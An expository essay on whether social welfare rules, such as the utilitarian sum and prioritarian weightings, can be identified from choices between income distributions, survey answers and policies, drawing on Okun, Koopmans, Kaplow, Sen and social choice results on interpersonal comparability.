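# Identifying social welfare aggregation rules from preference and behavioural data

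## What it would mean to identify an aggregation rule

A social welfare function (SWF), or aggregation rule, ranks outcomes for a group by how well each member's life goes. The best-known rule ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Economists usually start with such a rule and work out which policies it supports. The inverse problem is to recover the rule from the choices, survey answers or policies it produced. This problem often has more than one solution, because several rules can fit the same pattern of choices.

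One example is a transfer that the American economist Arthur Okun imagined in 1975, described in The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*. The government takes an average of $4,000 from each family in the top 5 percent, whose after-tax incomes averaged about $45,000 in 1974, and gives the money to families in the bottom 20 percent, who averaged about $5,000. There are four poor families for each rich one, so each poor family could receive $1,000 if nothing were lost. Okun compared the transfer to carrying money in a leaky bucket, because administration costs money and taxes and grants weaken incentives. He asked his readers how large a leak they would accept, and put his own limit at 60 percent.

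Suppose a government will transfer money from rich families to poor ones as long as no more than 60 percent is lost along the way. At that limit, a rich family gives up $4,000 and four poor families receive $400 each, or $1,600 in all, so the government in effect values a dollar for a poor family 2.5 times as much as a dollar for a rich one. Two analysts agree on that figure but explain it differently. One says that a dollar adds 2.5 times as much welfare to a poor family as to a rich one, and that the government simply adds up welfare. The other says that a dollar adds only 1.25 times as much, and that the government gives each unit of a poor family's welfare double weight. No number of further choices between income distributions would show which explanation is right.

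### Welfare, preference and utility

Welfare is how well a person's life goes, treated as a quantity. A preference is a ranking of options, and a person's choices are the usual evidence for it. Economists use "utility" in different ways. Some use it for welfare itself, as *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) does. Others use it for any number that represents a person's preferences, with higher numbers for options she ranks higher. Such a number need not measure how well her life goes. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function, whose expected value represents a person's choices between lotteries, is of this second kind. When an author uses "utilities" as the inputs to an SWF, the word must mean welfare for the rule to depend on how well people's lives go.

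The obstacle to identification is that a person's utility generally can't be observed, even though her options and actions may be (*What is the general Welfare?*, 2025). Observers therefore need to specify how welfare depends on things they can see, usually with a welfare function v that turns a good such as income into welfare. If v is concave, each extra dollar adds less welfare than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. The analyst who thinks the government merely adds up welfare attributes the whole factor of 2.5 to this effect.

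### Rules for combining welfare

Formally, a social welfare function (SWF) is a ranking of vectors with one number per person. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) uses this definition in a study of medical triage, where researchers often measure utility in life-years or survival probabilities. Kenneth Arrow used the same term for something different, a procedure that takes in people's rankings rather than their welfare levels. Utilitarianism ranks the vectors by the sum of their entries, which gives the same ranking as the average when the population is fixed.

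Prioritarianism gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Parfit (1995) wrote in *Equality or Priority?* that "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Formally, a prioritarian applies an increasing, concave priority function g to each person's welfare and then sums the results. Parfit compared the view to diminishing marginal utility, the empirical generalisation that resources usually do less for people who are better off. Prioritarianism adds the moral claim that welfare itself matters less when it goes to people who are better off. This claim makes sense only if a unit of welfare is the same size of benefit at every level, so that someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Equal sums of money do not meet this condition.

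A prioritarian need not object to inequality as such. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. He left open how much extra weight the worse off should get, so prioritarianism is a family of rules, one for each weighting function g. When an observer sees incomes rather than well-being, a prioritarian ranking depends on the composite function g(v(x)), where v(x) is the well-being a person gets from income x. This function mixes diminishing marginal utility, which comes from v, with priority to the worse off, which comes from g.

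The maximin and Nash rules also come up often. The maximin rule, which economists associate with John Rawls, ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. The Nash rule ranks them by the product of everyone's welfare. For positive welfare levels, it gives the same ranking as a prioritarian rule whose g is the logarithm, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-person example in which the utilitarian and maximin rules rank two decisions differently. One decision gives the two people welfare levels (3, 0) and the other gives (1, 1). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) has a similar example involving annotators, people whose judgements between AI outputs serve as training data. One answer from an AI system is worth 2 to every annotator, and another is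 worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Reduced to two people, that is (2, 2) against (3, 1). The scores under these two rules and two prioritarian rules of different strength are as follows.

| Rule | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: sum | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = w^0.8 | 2.41 | 2 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = √w | 1.73 | 2 | 2.73 | 2.83 |
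| Nash: product | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximin: minimum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing (3, 0) over (1, 1) does not show that someone is a utilitarian, since a mild prioritarian would make the same choice. With g(w) = w^p, a prioritarian switches to (1, 1) once p falls below about 0.63. The other pair is more useful for telling a utilitarian from a prioritarian, because only the utilitarian in the table is indifferent.

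Pardeshi and colleagues place these rules on a single scale using the power mean, which raises each person's welfare to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Utilitarianism is p = 1, the Nash rule is p = 0, and maximin is p = −∞. Every finite p below 1 gives a prioritarian rule, with more priority to the worse off as p falls. If an observer knew everyone's welfare, and knew that the rule belonged to this family and gave everyone equal weight, she would only need to find p. In Okun's example, however, she has data on incomes, not welfare.

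### The definition of identifiability

The concept of identification comes from econometrics. In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, Koopmans (1949) considered the market for a single good, where an observer sees the price and quantity in each period. Each observation is the point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift for unrecorded reasons. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as the demand equation. Any data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the false one, so no number of observations can show that it is false.

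An observer can identify the demand line for a crop if she assumes that rainfall affects supply but does not enter the demand equation. Any mixture of the two equations would then include rainfall, so she can tell the true demand equation from the mixtures. This works only if rainfall does affect supply. She still cannot identify the supply line, because nothing in this model shifts demand alone.

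In the case of aggregation rules the unknown is a pair. It consists of a rule R and an assignment of welfare W, which states how well off each person is in each outcome. Given some account of how people choose or answer, each pair would generate certain data. The definition is then:

> A rule R is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would exclude every other rule, whichever admissible assignment of welfare that rule is paired with.

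Two formulas count as the same rule if they rank all welfare vectors alike, so doubling the sum does not make a new rule. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a general definition of identifiability that fits this case well. A pair (R, W) of a rule and welfare levels is admissible if the observer's assumptions permit it, and λ(R, W) is the data that the pair would generate. The rule is identifiable at data ℓ if every admissible pair with λ(R, W) = ℓ contains the same R, and identifiable everywhere if this holds for every ℓ that could arise. These pairs may still differ in W, so an observer could in principle learn the rule without learning the welfare levels, or the other way round.

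The small example above illustrates the difference between "at ℓ" and "everywhere". Suppose the welfare numbers are known, the rule is an equally weighted power mean, and the only data are one person's ranking of (3, 1) and (2, 2). If she is indifferent, p must be 1 and the rule is identified. If she prefers (2, 2), p could be anything below 1. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls an unknown partially identified, or set identified, when the data rule out some candidates but leave others. If the same person also prefers (3, 0) to (1, 1), p must lie between about 0.63 and 1, so she is a fairly mild prioritarian, though the data don't determine the exact value of p.

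Lewbel argues that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment, and identifying an aggregation rule depends mostly on the assumptions about W. Someone who assumes that income is welfare can learn a good deal about the rule from choices between incomes, but someone who allows any increasing v cannot rule out either analyst's position in the leaky-bucket dispute. The triage literature makes a similar assumption when it measures welfare in life-years. A claim that the data identify the rule is therefore incomplete until its author lists the welfare assignments that have been excluded, and it is worth reading that list before the estimate.

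### Scarce and noisy data

Koopmans separated failure of identification from having too few observations by supposing that the observer knows the full probability distribution of the data, which a finite sample can only approach, and asking what she would still not know. Noise is ordinarily a sample-size problem, because more data can overcome it. Pardeshi and colleagues study a learner who sees comparisons between known welfare vectors, with a share ρ of the comparisons reversed at random. In their bounds, the number of comparisons the learner needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when 10 percent are reversed and 25 when 40 percent are.

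At ρ = 1/2 the comparisons are coin flips, so the factor is infinite and the noise becomes an identification problem. The leaky-bucket dispute is an identification problem even without noise, because the government's limit is known exactly and both explanations fit it.

### The rule followed, the rule endorsed and the right rule

People who say they want to find "society's" aggregation rule may mean any of three things. One is the rule that a decision-maker follows. Pardeshi and colleagues consider American health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic, whose decisions on closing schools or requiring masks helped some people and hurt others. They ask which SWF the officials were trying to maximise, if any. But officials also have to deal with courts, budgets and voters, so their decisions may fit no rule, or fit one that they would disown.

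A researcher can instead ask which rule people endorse. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asks respondents to state the social value of one extra unit of utility for people at seven levels, from 3 to 9, and measures how fast that value falls as the level rises. If it does not fall, the respondent endorses the utilitarian sum. Because the question is about welfare rather than money, this method avoids the leaky-bucket problem, but only if respondents take the step from 3 to 4 to be the same size of benefit as the step from 8 to 9. A respondent who thinks the lower step is a bigger improvement will seem to favour priority for the worse off when she may only be adding up benefits.

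Data bear directly only on which rule decision-makers follow and which rule people endorse, not on which rule is right. Okun told his readers that their answer "cannot be right or wrong". Parfit evidently thought the matter could be argued, and he did so using imagined cases. If inequality is bad in itself, for example, then blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement even if it did nothing for the blind, and many people find that impossible to believe. Counting how many governments or survey respondents behave like prioritarians does not settle that kind of argument. A survey would bear on it if the right rule were whatever rule the public endorses, but that premise is itself a moral claim and needs its own defence.

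The data researchers have used for those two purposes include choices between income distributions, choices by individuals and societies under risk, experiments comparing aversion to risk with aversion to inequality, self-reported well-being, the record of government policy, and annotators' comparisons of outputs for training AI systems. Choices between income distributions are the most familiar of these and reveal the least about welfare itself.

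## Why choices between income distributions do not settle the rule

An observer cannot tell whether a society is utilitarian or prioritarian from its choices between income distributions, even if she can present it with any two lists of incomes, one income per person, and learn which list it prefers or that it is indifferent. This is true even if nobody faces any risk and everyone turns income into welfare in the same way.

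### The composite function

Suppose the society is prioritarian, and let f(x) = g(v(x)). The society ranks income lists by the sum of f, so v and g affect its choices only through f. With enough choices, the observer can work out f except for its zero and unit, which do not affect the ranking.

She cannot divide f into its two parts. Take any other welfare function v* that always rises with income. Each welfare level then comes from exactly one income, so an analyst can work back from the level to the income. He can define a new priority function g* by taking a welfare level, finding the income that produces it under v*, and applying f to that income. For every income x,

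g*(v*(x)) = f(x) = g(v(x)).

The new pair ranks all income lists as the true pair does, so no choice between lists can be evidence against it. The argument also works if the society ranks income lists by a method other than adding up, because the analyst can still use v* to translate welfare levels back into incomes and then rank the incomes by that method.

The data limit v in one way if the observer assumes that the society is either utilitarian or prioritarian. In that case g* cannot be strictly convex, so v* can be no more sharply curved than f. She can always choose f itself as the welfare function, which makes g* a straight line and the society utilitarian, so the data never rule out utilitarianism. If she instead sets welfare equal to income, g* is the same as f, and she attributes all the apparent concern for the poor to priority.

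Model A ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, where welfare is ln x, the natural logarithm of income x. Model B ranks them by the sum of 2 ln(welfare), where welfare is √x. Since 2 ln √x = ln x, the models have the same composite function of income, and both rank the two income lists below equally.

| | Incomes 10,000 and 40,000 | Incomes 20,000 and 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: welfare levels | 9.21 and 10.60 | 9.90 and 9.90 |
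| Model A: total welfare | 19.81 | 19.81 |
| Model B: welfare levels | 100 and 200 | 141.4 and 141.4 |
| Model B: total welfare | 300 | 282.8 |
| Both models: sum of f | 19.81 | 19.81 |

Moving from the unequal incomes to the equal ones takes 20,000 from the richer person and gives 10,000 to the poorer one, so half the money is lost. In Model A, the poorer person gains as much welfare as the richer one loses, about 0.69. In Model B, the poorer person gains 41 and the richer one loses 59, but the society accepts the lower total because the gain goes to someone worse off. In both models, the observer sees only that the society is indifferent between the two distributions.

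This ambiguity appears in economists' own formulas. In 1971 James Mirrlees simulated optimal income taxes with a formula that applied a concave function to each person's utility, which closely resembles a priority function. Kaplow (2008), in *Concavity of utility, concavity of welfare, and redistribution of income*, notes that Mirrlees later endorsed utilitarianism and wrote that he had meant the concave function as part of utility. This reinterpretation did not change the optimal taxes in the simulations.

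### Is the difference only verbal?

The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is really distinct from utilitarianism, because g(w) can replace w in the sum, and calling g(w) "welfare" would make every prioritarian a utilitarian. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) replies that w and g(w) give different sizes for the same benefit. On Model B's welfare scale, a rise from 100 to 110 is the same size as a rise from 200 to 210, but after the logarithm, the rise from 100 is almost twice as large. The two scales cannot both correctly measure how much people gain, and according to the entry, an analyst should choose between them on grounds independent of the moral rule.

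Sen (1979) made a similar point in *Equality of What?* about utility scales that have moral importance built into them. An analyst can always assign utility numbers so that an extra unit has the same social importance for everyone, and anyone who accepts those numbers has to be a utilitarian. Sen thought this utilitarianism was "non-controversial mainly because it says so little". Utilitarianism is open to real dispute only if utility describes something about people's lives, as utilitarians have traditionally said it does.

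An observer might therefore try asking people about welfare directly. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001), subjects judged distributions of money or life expectancy and rated how good each individual's outcome was. They then judged the distributions again, with utility ratings in place of the dollars or years. Both times, they were less sensitive to changes at the top of the scale, and to the same degree, even though the ratings already accounted for diminishing marginal utility.

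A prioritarian could see this as direct evidence of a concave g. Greene and Baron think instead that people extend an intuition about goods to utility itself, as if utility had its own diminishing utility. The similar size of the two effects seems to me to be what their explanation would predict, whereas a separate moral principle could have had any strength.

 

### One number, many explanations

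The ambiguity is simple when both functions have constant curvature. Let welfare be v(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ). When income rises by 1 percent, the welfare from an extra dollar falls by about ρ percent. Let the priority function be g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ). When welfare rises by 1 percent, the value of an extra unit of welfare falls by about γ percent. The observer sees only η, the curvature of the composite g(v(x)), or how fast the social value of an extra dollar falls as income rises.

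If ρ is below 1, welfare is proportional to x^(1−ρ), and applying g makes the composite proportional to x raised to the power (1−ρ)(1−γ). A composite with curvature η is proportional to x^(1−η). Kaplow derives the resulting formula, with different letters:

1 − η = (1 − ρ)(1 − γ).

η is not the sum of the two curvatures. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 2, it is 1.5 rather than 2.5, because g acts on welfare, which varies less than income. Someone with four times the income has only twice the welfare.

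Suppose the observer finds that η = 1.5. The society then values an extra dollar for one person eight times as much as an extra dollar for someone with four times the income. All the pairs below are consistent with η = 1.5.

| ρ | γ | Extra welfare from a dollar, poorer relative to richer | Value of a unit of welfare, poorer relative to richer | Value of a dollar, poorer relative to richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
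| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 3.48 | 2.30 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

In the first four rows, γ rises from 1.5 to 6 while priority explains less and less of the factor of eight. A high estimate of γ may therefore result only from the analyst assuming a large ρ, and it does not show that priority accounts for much of a society's concern for the poor.

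The same problem affects people who state the value of η they favour. Kaplow discusses the economist Nicholas Stern, who wrote in 1976 that he preferred the social value of an extra dollar to fall with the square of income, which means η = 2. If ρ is close to 0, this preference is much more egalitarian than utilitarianism. If ρ is above 2, it is less egalitarian, and g would have to give extra weight to people who are better off. Kaplow objects that a person's moral rule should not change in this way in response to new evidence about ρ. He would estimate ρ from people's choices under risk, which requires assumptions of its own.

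### Where zero welfare lies

The last row of the table poses no problem for a utilitarian, who only adds welfare up. Combining a ρ of 1 or more with a priority function is harder. When ρ is below 1, the formula for v gives zero welfare at zero income and positive welfare at every higher income. When ρ is 1, v is ln x, which is zero at an income of one unit, whether that unit is a dollar or a thousand dollars. When ρ is above 1, the formula gives negative welfare at every income.

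The usual priority function often fails when welfare is negative, because most fractional powers of a negative number are undefined. The formula for η also gives strange results. If ρ and γ are both 2, η is 0, as if two reasons for helping the poor had cancelled out. Kaplow shows that letting γ be negative when welfare is negative repairs the algebra, so that ρ = 2 and γ = −2 give η = 4.

An analyst can also add a constant to everyone's welfare so that welfare is positive at ordinary incomes. A utilitarian ranking does not depend on the constant, but a prioritarian ranking usually does. In Kaplow's example, welfare is ln x, the priority function is also a logarithm, and two people have incomes of $10,000 and $100,000. An extra dollar adds ten times as much welfare for the poorer person. Their welfare levels are about 9.2 and 11.5, so a unit of welfare counts 1.25 times as much for the poorer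 person, and a dollar counts 12.5 times as much.

If the analyst measures income in thousands of dollars, the welfare levels become 2.3 and 4.6, and a dollar counts 20 times as much for the poorer person. If the analyst measures income in tens of thousands, the poorer person's welfare is zero, and the logarithm of zero is not finite. The people and their incomes stay the same, and the change of unit alters only the income at which welfare is zero.

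Kaplow's more general formula shows why this matters:

η = ρ + εγ,

where ε is the percentage by which welfare rises when income rises by 1 percent. With constant curvature below 1, ε is 1−ρ, and the earlier formula follows. With logarithmic welfare and incomes in dollars, ε is only about 0.1 in the example. Kaplow infers that moderate priority may add little to the case for redistribution between the middle class and the rich, and that it matters more near the bottom, where welfare is close to zero. This conclusion depends on where the zero really is. He treats that as a factual question, and suggests looking at what people do to reduce their risk of death. Choices between income distributions offer no help with it.

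Mirrlees's formula avoids the problem of choosing a zero point for utility. He used logarithmic utility of consumption and an exponential function, −e^(−βU)/β, which gives η = 1 + β. Adding a constant to everyone's utility multiplies every term by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. But rescaling utility changes the ranking unless the analyst also adjusts β.

Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, uses currencies to explain how a nonlinear rule must be adjusted when the units change. If a dollar is worth 100 yen, a rule that applies g to incomes in dollars must apply g to 0.01 times the incomes in yen to give the same ranking in either currency. An analyst who changes the welfare scale must make the same kind of correction, which is possible only if the analyst has already fixed a zero and a unit.

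### What the choices can rule out

Choices between income distributions do reveal any feature of a rule that depends only on who is better off, worse off or unaffected. Since v always rises with income, these comparisons are the same in incomes as in welfare levels, whichever v is correct. One such feature is separability, which means the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. Utilitarian and prioritarian rules are both separable, because both add up a separate term for each person.

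Rank-dependent egalitarian rules are not separable. A generalised Gini rule, for example, ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each rank a fixed weight, with the largest weight at the bottom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three people and weights of 3, 2 and 1. Its numbers are welfare levels, but they can also be incomes in thousands if welfare is proportional to income. In one distribution, Able has 50 and Baker has 100. In the other, Able has 54 and Baker has 90. Rick's income is the same in both.

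| Rick's income | Score if Able has 50 and Baker 100 | Score if Able has 54 and Baker 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 390 | 392 |
| 10 | 230 | 228 |

The society prefers incomes of 54 and 90 to 50 and 100 when Rick has 70, but reverses that preference when he has 10. No sum of f can produce this reversal, because Rick's income adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. An observer who sees it can reject utilitarianism and every prioritarian rule without knowing v, but she must assume that each person's welfare depends only on his own income. If Able minds being poorer than Rick, Rick's income affects Able's welfare, and even a utilitarian might reverse the choice.

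Rank-dependent rules satisfy a weaker condition that Sakamoto calls rank-separability, under which a person can affect the ranking of two outcomes only if their level or position differs between the outcomes. Rick could move from 70 to 80 in both outcomes without reversing the choice, since he would still be in the middle. If the observer found reversals only when someone's position changed, she would have good reason to suspect a rank-dependent rule.

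The observer could also look at transfers between people with almost equal incomes. If f is smooth, a dollar has nearly the same value for either of them, so a utilitarian or a prioritarian accepts almost no leak. A rule that gives the poorer of two people a weight of 2 and the richer a weight of 1 allows a leak of nearly half, however small the gap between their incomes. These weights are therefore identifiable even though v is unknown. If the rule also applied a concave g to welfare, the observer still could not separate g from v.

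Choices between income distributions can also reveal a refusal to make any trade-offs. The leximin rule is maximin with ties broken by the second-worst-off person's welfare, then the third, and so on. It uses only the order of welfare levels, so it ranks income lists the same way for every v. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how strict the rule is with a pill that can either keep one person's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure a whole group of a serious illness. If the person with headaches is even slightly worse off than everyone in the group, leximin requires giving him the pill.

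No sum of a continuous f can match leximin's ranking, because a given gain to a richer person adds a definite amount to the sum and a small enough loss to a poorer person subtracts less. With unlimited data the observer would find a trade that the prioritarian accepts and leximin rejects, but with limited data she might not, because a prioritarian with a very large γ rejects almost all the trades that leximin rejects.

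The Pigou–Dalton principle separates utilitarianism from prioritarianism. It holds that moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them and affects nobody else. Prioritarians accept the principle, while utilitarians are indifferent to such transfers. The observer can check whether the society favours similar transfers of income, but a utilitarian with a concave v favours those too. She would have to know v to tell which income transfers take as much welfare from one person as they give the other.

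### When the difference matters

As long as the same good goes to the same kind of people, the composite f is enough to predict or recommend every choice, without dividing it into its parts. Some choices do not even require knowing the exact shape of f. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, compared distributions with the same mean income by their Lorenz curves, which plot the share of income going to the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on. If the curves do not cross, every increasing and concave f favours the more equal distribution. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and welfare in market economies*, call the function in this result a "utility (or evaluation)" function, and the result holds under either description.

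*Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* recounts that Atkinson also measured inequality by how much income a society would give up to eliminate it. In the earlier example, society would give up 10,000 of the 50,000, or 20 percent, under both Model A and Model B. The measure depends on the composite, so utilitarians and prioritarians can use it equally well.

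The models can disagree when the good being distributed is not income. Suppose a medical treatment would add the same small amount of welfare to either of two people, one with an income of 10,000 and the other with 40,000. Under Model A, it makes no difference who gets the treatment, but under Model B, the treatment has twice as much value if it goes to the poorer person, because that person's welfare is 100 and the richer person's is 200.

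They can also disagree when people differ in how much welfare they get from income. Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as someone else does. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum between them would give the disabled person less income, even though he already gets less utility from any given amount. Sen did not claim that disability always has this effect. Someone can have low total welfare and still gain more than others from an extra dollar, in which case a utilitarian would give him more.

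Suppose Sen's two people share 30,000, with h going to the person who gets half the welfare from the same income and k to the other. Model A maximises ½ ln h + ln k. At the best division, the last dollar adds the same welfare to each person, so 1/(2h) = 1/k, which gives h = 10,000 and k = 20,000. In Model B, the welfare levels are ½√h and √k. Since 2 ln(½√h) = ln h − 2 ln 2, halving the first person's welfare only subtracts a constant, so each person receives 15,000.

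The explanations of η = 1.5 differ by even more. With constant curvature, the best ratio of h to k is ½ raised to the power (1−γ)/η. In the utilitarian row below, where the formula for v would make welfare negative, "half" applies to the welfare from each extra dollar.

| Explanation of η = 1.5 | Income for the person who gets half the welfare | Income for the other person |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1.5, γ = 0 (utilitarian) | 11,600 | 18,400 |
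| ρ = 0, γ = 1.5 | 16,700 | 13,300 |
| ρ = 0.5, γ = 2 | 18,400 | 11,600 |
| ρ = 0.75, γ = 3 | 21,500 | 8,500 |

An observer who already knew that one person got half as much welfare as the other from the same income could use a single division of income to tell Model A from Model B. Without that knowledge, she can infer much less from the division. An equal split fits Model B, but it also fits Model A if the two people are alike, or if the society gives double weight to the welfare of the person who gets less from the same income.

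The claim that someone gets half as much welfare also presupposes a zero point. Suppose Model B's welfare is zero at an income of 2,500, so that v is √x − 50. Changing g to 2 ln(w + 50) leaves the composite unchanged, so the model still ranks all distributions between ordinary people as Model A does. But a person who gets half the welfare now has ½(√x − 50), and the best division of the 30,000 gives her about 12,200 rather than 15,000. Under Model A she still gets 10,000, because adding a constant to welfare does not change a utilitarian ranking. Both models still need a common unit, since "half" compares one person's welfare with another's.

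## Scales and weights for comparing welfare between people

The examples so far used one scale for everyone's welfare, but people's preferences do not supply such a scale. If Ann's choices show only how she ranks her options, any numbers that keep the options in that order represent her choices. Her choices between lotteries narrow the numbers down to a vNM utility function, but its zero and unit are still arbitrary. Neither kind of choice shows how her numbers compare with Ben's.

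A rule for combining people's welfare numbers is usable only if it ranks outcomes the same way whichever acceptable numbers an analyst picks. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes such requirements as informational constraints because they exclude certain information from judgements of welfare.

Suppose an observer has unlimited data on how a society ranks outcomes, and knows everyone's welfare except for some set of possible rescalings. She can identify the society's rule exactly when it meets the same condition, that the rescalings do not change its ranking. If a rule fits the data with one set of welfare numbers, a version corrected for the rescaling fits with any rescaled set, just as a rule for incomes in dollars has a counterpart for incomes in yen. If the corrected version is always the same rule, she has identified it. Otherwise, at least two rules fit, and more data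 will not separate them.

### What each kind of comparison allows

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules survive under three basic conditions. Independence means that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those two options. The strong Pareto principle counts an option as better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Anonymity means that it makes no difference which person has which utility. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reviews these results and adds ratio scales, which have a fixed zero.

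The table lists the rules that meet all three conditions. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers has meaning, and cardinal if the relative sizes of gains also have meaning. The letters a and b stand for numbers, with b positive, and a subscript i means the number can differ from person to person.

| Informational basis | Rescalings of utility u that must not matter | Rules that survive |
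|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison between people | Any increasing function, different for each person | None |
| Cardinal, no comparison between people | aᵢ + bᵢu | None |
| Ordinal, levels comparable | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Leximin, if the rule is also separable and does not always favour the best-off |
| Cardinal, units comparable | aᵢ + bu | The utilitarian sum |
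| Cardinal, fully comparable | a + bu | The sum, leximin and rank-weighted sums, among others |
| Ratio scale, comparable | bu | Power means as well |

Without comparisons between people, Arrow's impossibility theorem leaves only dictatorship, in which one named person's preferences always prevail, and anonymity excludes that. Knowing the sizes of each person's own gains does not help, because comparing two of one person's gains requires at least three options, and under independence the planner can consider only two at a time. An observer who knows only people's separate vNM utilities could therefore identify a dictator, but could not identify a rule that respects the Pareto principle and treats people alike.

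If units are comparable but levels are not, the planner can say that Ann gains more than Ben loses, but not that Ann is better off than Ben. In the earlier choice between (3, 1) and (2, 2), each person's zero is arbitrary, so the planner may subtract 2 from the first person's numbers and 1 from the second's. The choice is then between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which differ only in who gets the 1. An anonymous rule ranks these equally, so it must also rank the original pair equally. Preferring (2, 2) because it is more equal would require knowing who is worse off. Without anonymity, the planner can use a weighted sum of utilities with any weights.

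If only levels are comparable, the sizes of gains have no meaning. In a choice between (3, 0) and (1, 1), an increasing function could turn the 3 into 1,000 or 1.01, so the rule cannot depend on how much the better-off person would gain. Roberts reports that an anonymous rule must then rank outcomes by the utility at one fixed position, such as the median, and that a minimal concern for equity makes it the lowest position. d'Aspremont and Gevers reach leximin by adding separability and ruling out the rule that always favours the best-off. The observer in the previous section had this kind of information, because she knew only that welfare rises with income in the same way for everyone. She could recognise leximin but could not tell utilitarians from prioritarians.

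Utilitarianism also satisfies the two conditions that d'Aspremont and Gevers add for leximin, so the two rules differ only in the comparisons of welfare they need. Anyone who accepts the other conditions and assumes that only units of welfare are comparable between people has therefore settled on utilitarianism before looking at any choice data.

Full comparability, which permits comparisons of both levels and gains, still excludes most prioritarian rules. Adding a constant to everyone's utility doesn't change any comparison of levels or gains, but it usually changes a prioritarian ranking, as the previous section explained. In Roberts's example, a rule that is compatible with full comparability and indifferent between (10, 10) and (8, 14) must also be indifferent between (10, 10) and (6, 18), because doubling all the gaps only changes the unit. A rank-weighted sum that gives the worse-off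 person a weight of 2 and the better-off person a weight of 1 meets this requirement, since all three pairs score 30, but it cannot become more averse to inequality as the gap widens.

A ratio scale fixes the zero, and prioritarian rules based on powers or logarithms can then be used for positive utilities. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) uses this classification to set an objective for AI agents that make social decisions, and adopts the power mean. For full comparability, the paper lists only the minimum, the maximum and the sum, but rank-weighted sums also meet its stated conditions. Excluding rank-weighted sums requires a further condition such as separability.

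Roberts distinguishes meaningless information from information that is merely unavailable. If comparisons of welfare levels between people are meaningless, a rule that needs them makes no sense. If they are only unavailable, a society might well be following such a rule, but an observer cannot identify it until she finds a way to estimate the comparisons.

### A person's weight and the scale of their utility

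Suppose Ann and Ben face three options, x, y and z, and an analyst has assigned the utilities below.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with each person's utility running from 0 to 1 | Sum with Ben's utility multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | **10** | 1 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | **1.27** | 26 |
| z | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | **30** |

Option x has the highest sum of the original utilities. If we divide Ann's numbers by 10 and Ben's by 3, so that each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, y has the highest sum. If we instead multiply Ben's original numbers by 10 and leave Ann's unchanged, z has the highest sum. All three columns represent the same preferences, including preferences between lotteries.

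Now suppose the rule is a weighted sum in which a unit of Ben's utility counts k times as much as a unit of Ann's. The totals are 10 for x, 6 + 2k for y and 3k for z, so x has the highest total if k is below 2, y if k is between 2 and 6, and z if k is above 6. If a planner using this rule chooses y, her k is between 2 and 6. If she also ranks lotteries by their expected totals and is indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y, then 3k = 8 + k, so k is 4.

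The data determine only the product of Ben's weight and the scale of his utilities, so even this exact figure does not show that Ben counts for more. Doubling all of Ben's utilities and halving his weight leaves every total unchanged. A planner who favours Ben could therefore make the same choices as one who thinks the analyst has understated what is at stake for him.

The Nash rule avoids this difficulty because multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the rule picks y in the example whatever the units. But its choice depends on where each person's zero is set. If the analyst adds 10 to each of Ben's utilities, the products become 100, 72 and 0, and the rule picks x.

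John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from choices under risk, leaves the weights undetermined in the same way. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) show how far a planner's choices can determine them. They ask how much probability the planner would move from Ann's best option to her worst in return for moving a small amount from Ben's worst option to his best, with everyone else unaffected. The first amount divided by the second is the ratio of Ben's weight to Ann's when both utilities run from 0 to 1. For the planner with k = 4, Ben's full range is worth 4 × 3 = 12 and Ann's is worth 10, so the ratio is 1.2. On the analyst's original scale it was 4. If Ann and Ben had identical preferences, no choice would benefit one at the other's expense, so the planner's choices would not reveal a ratio.

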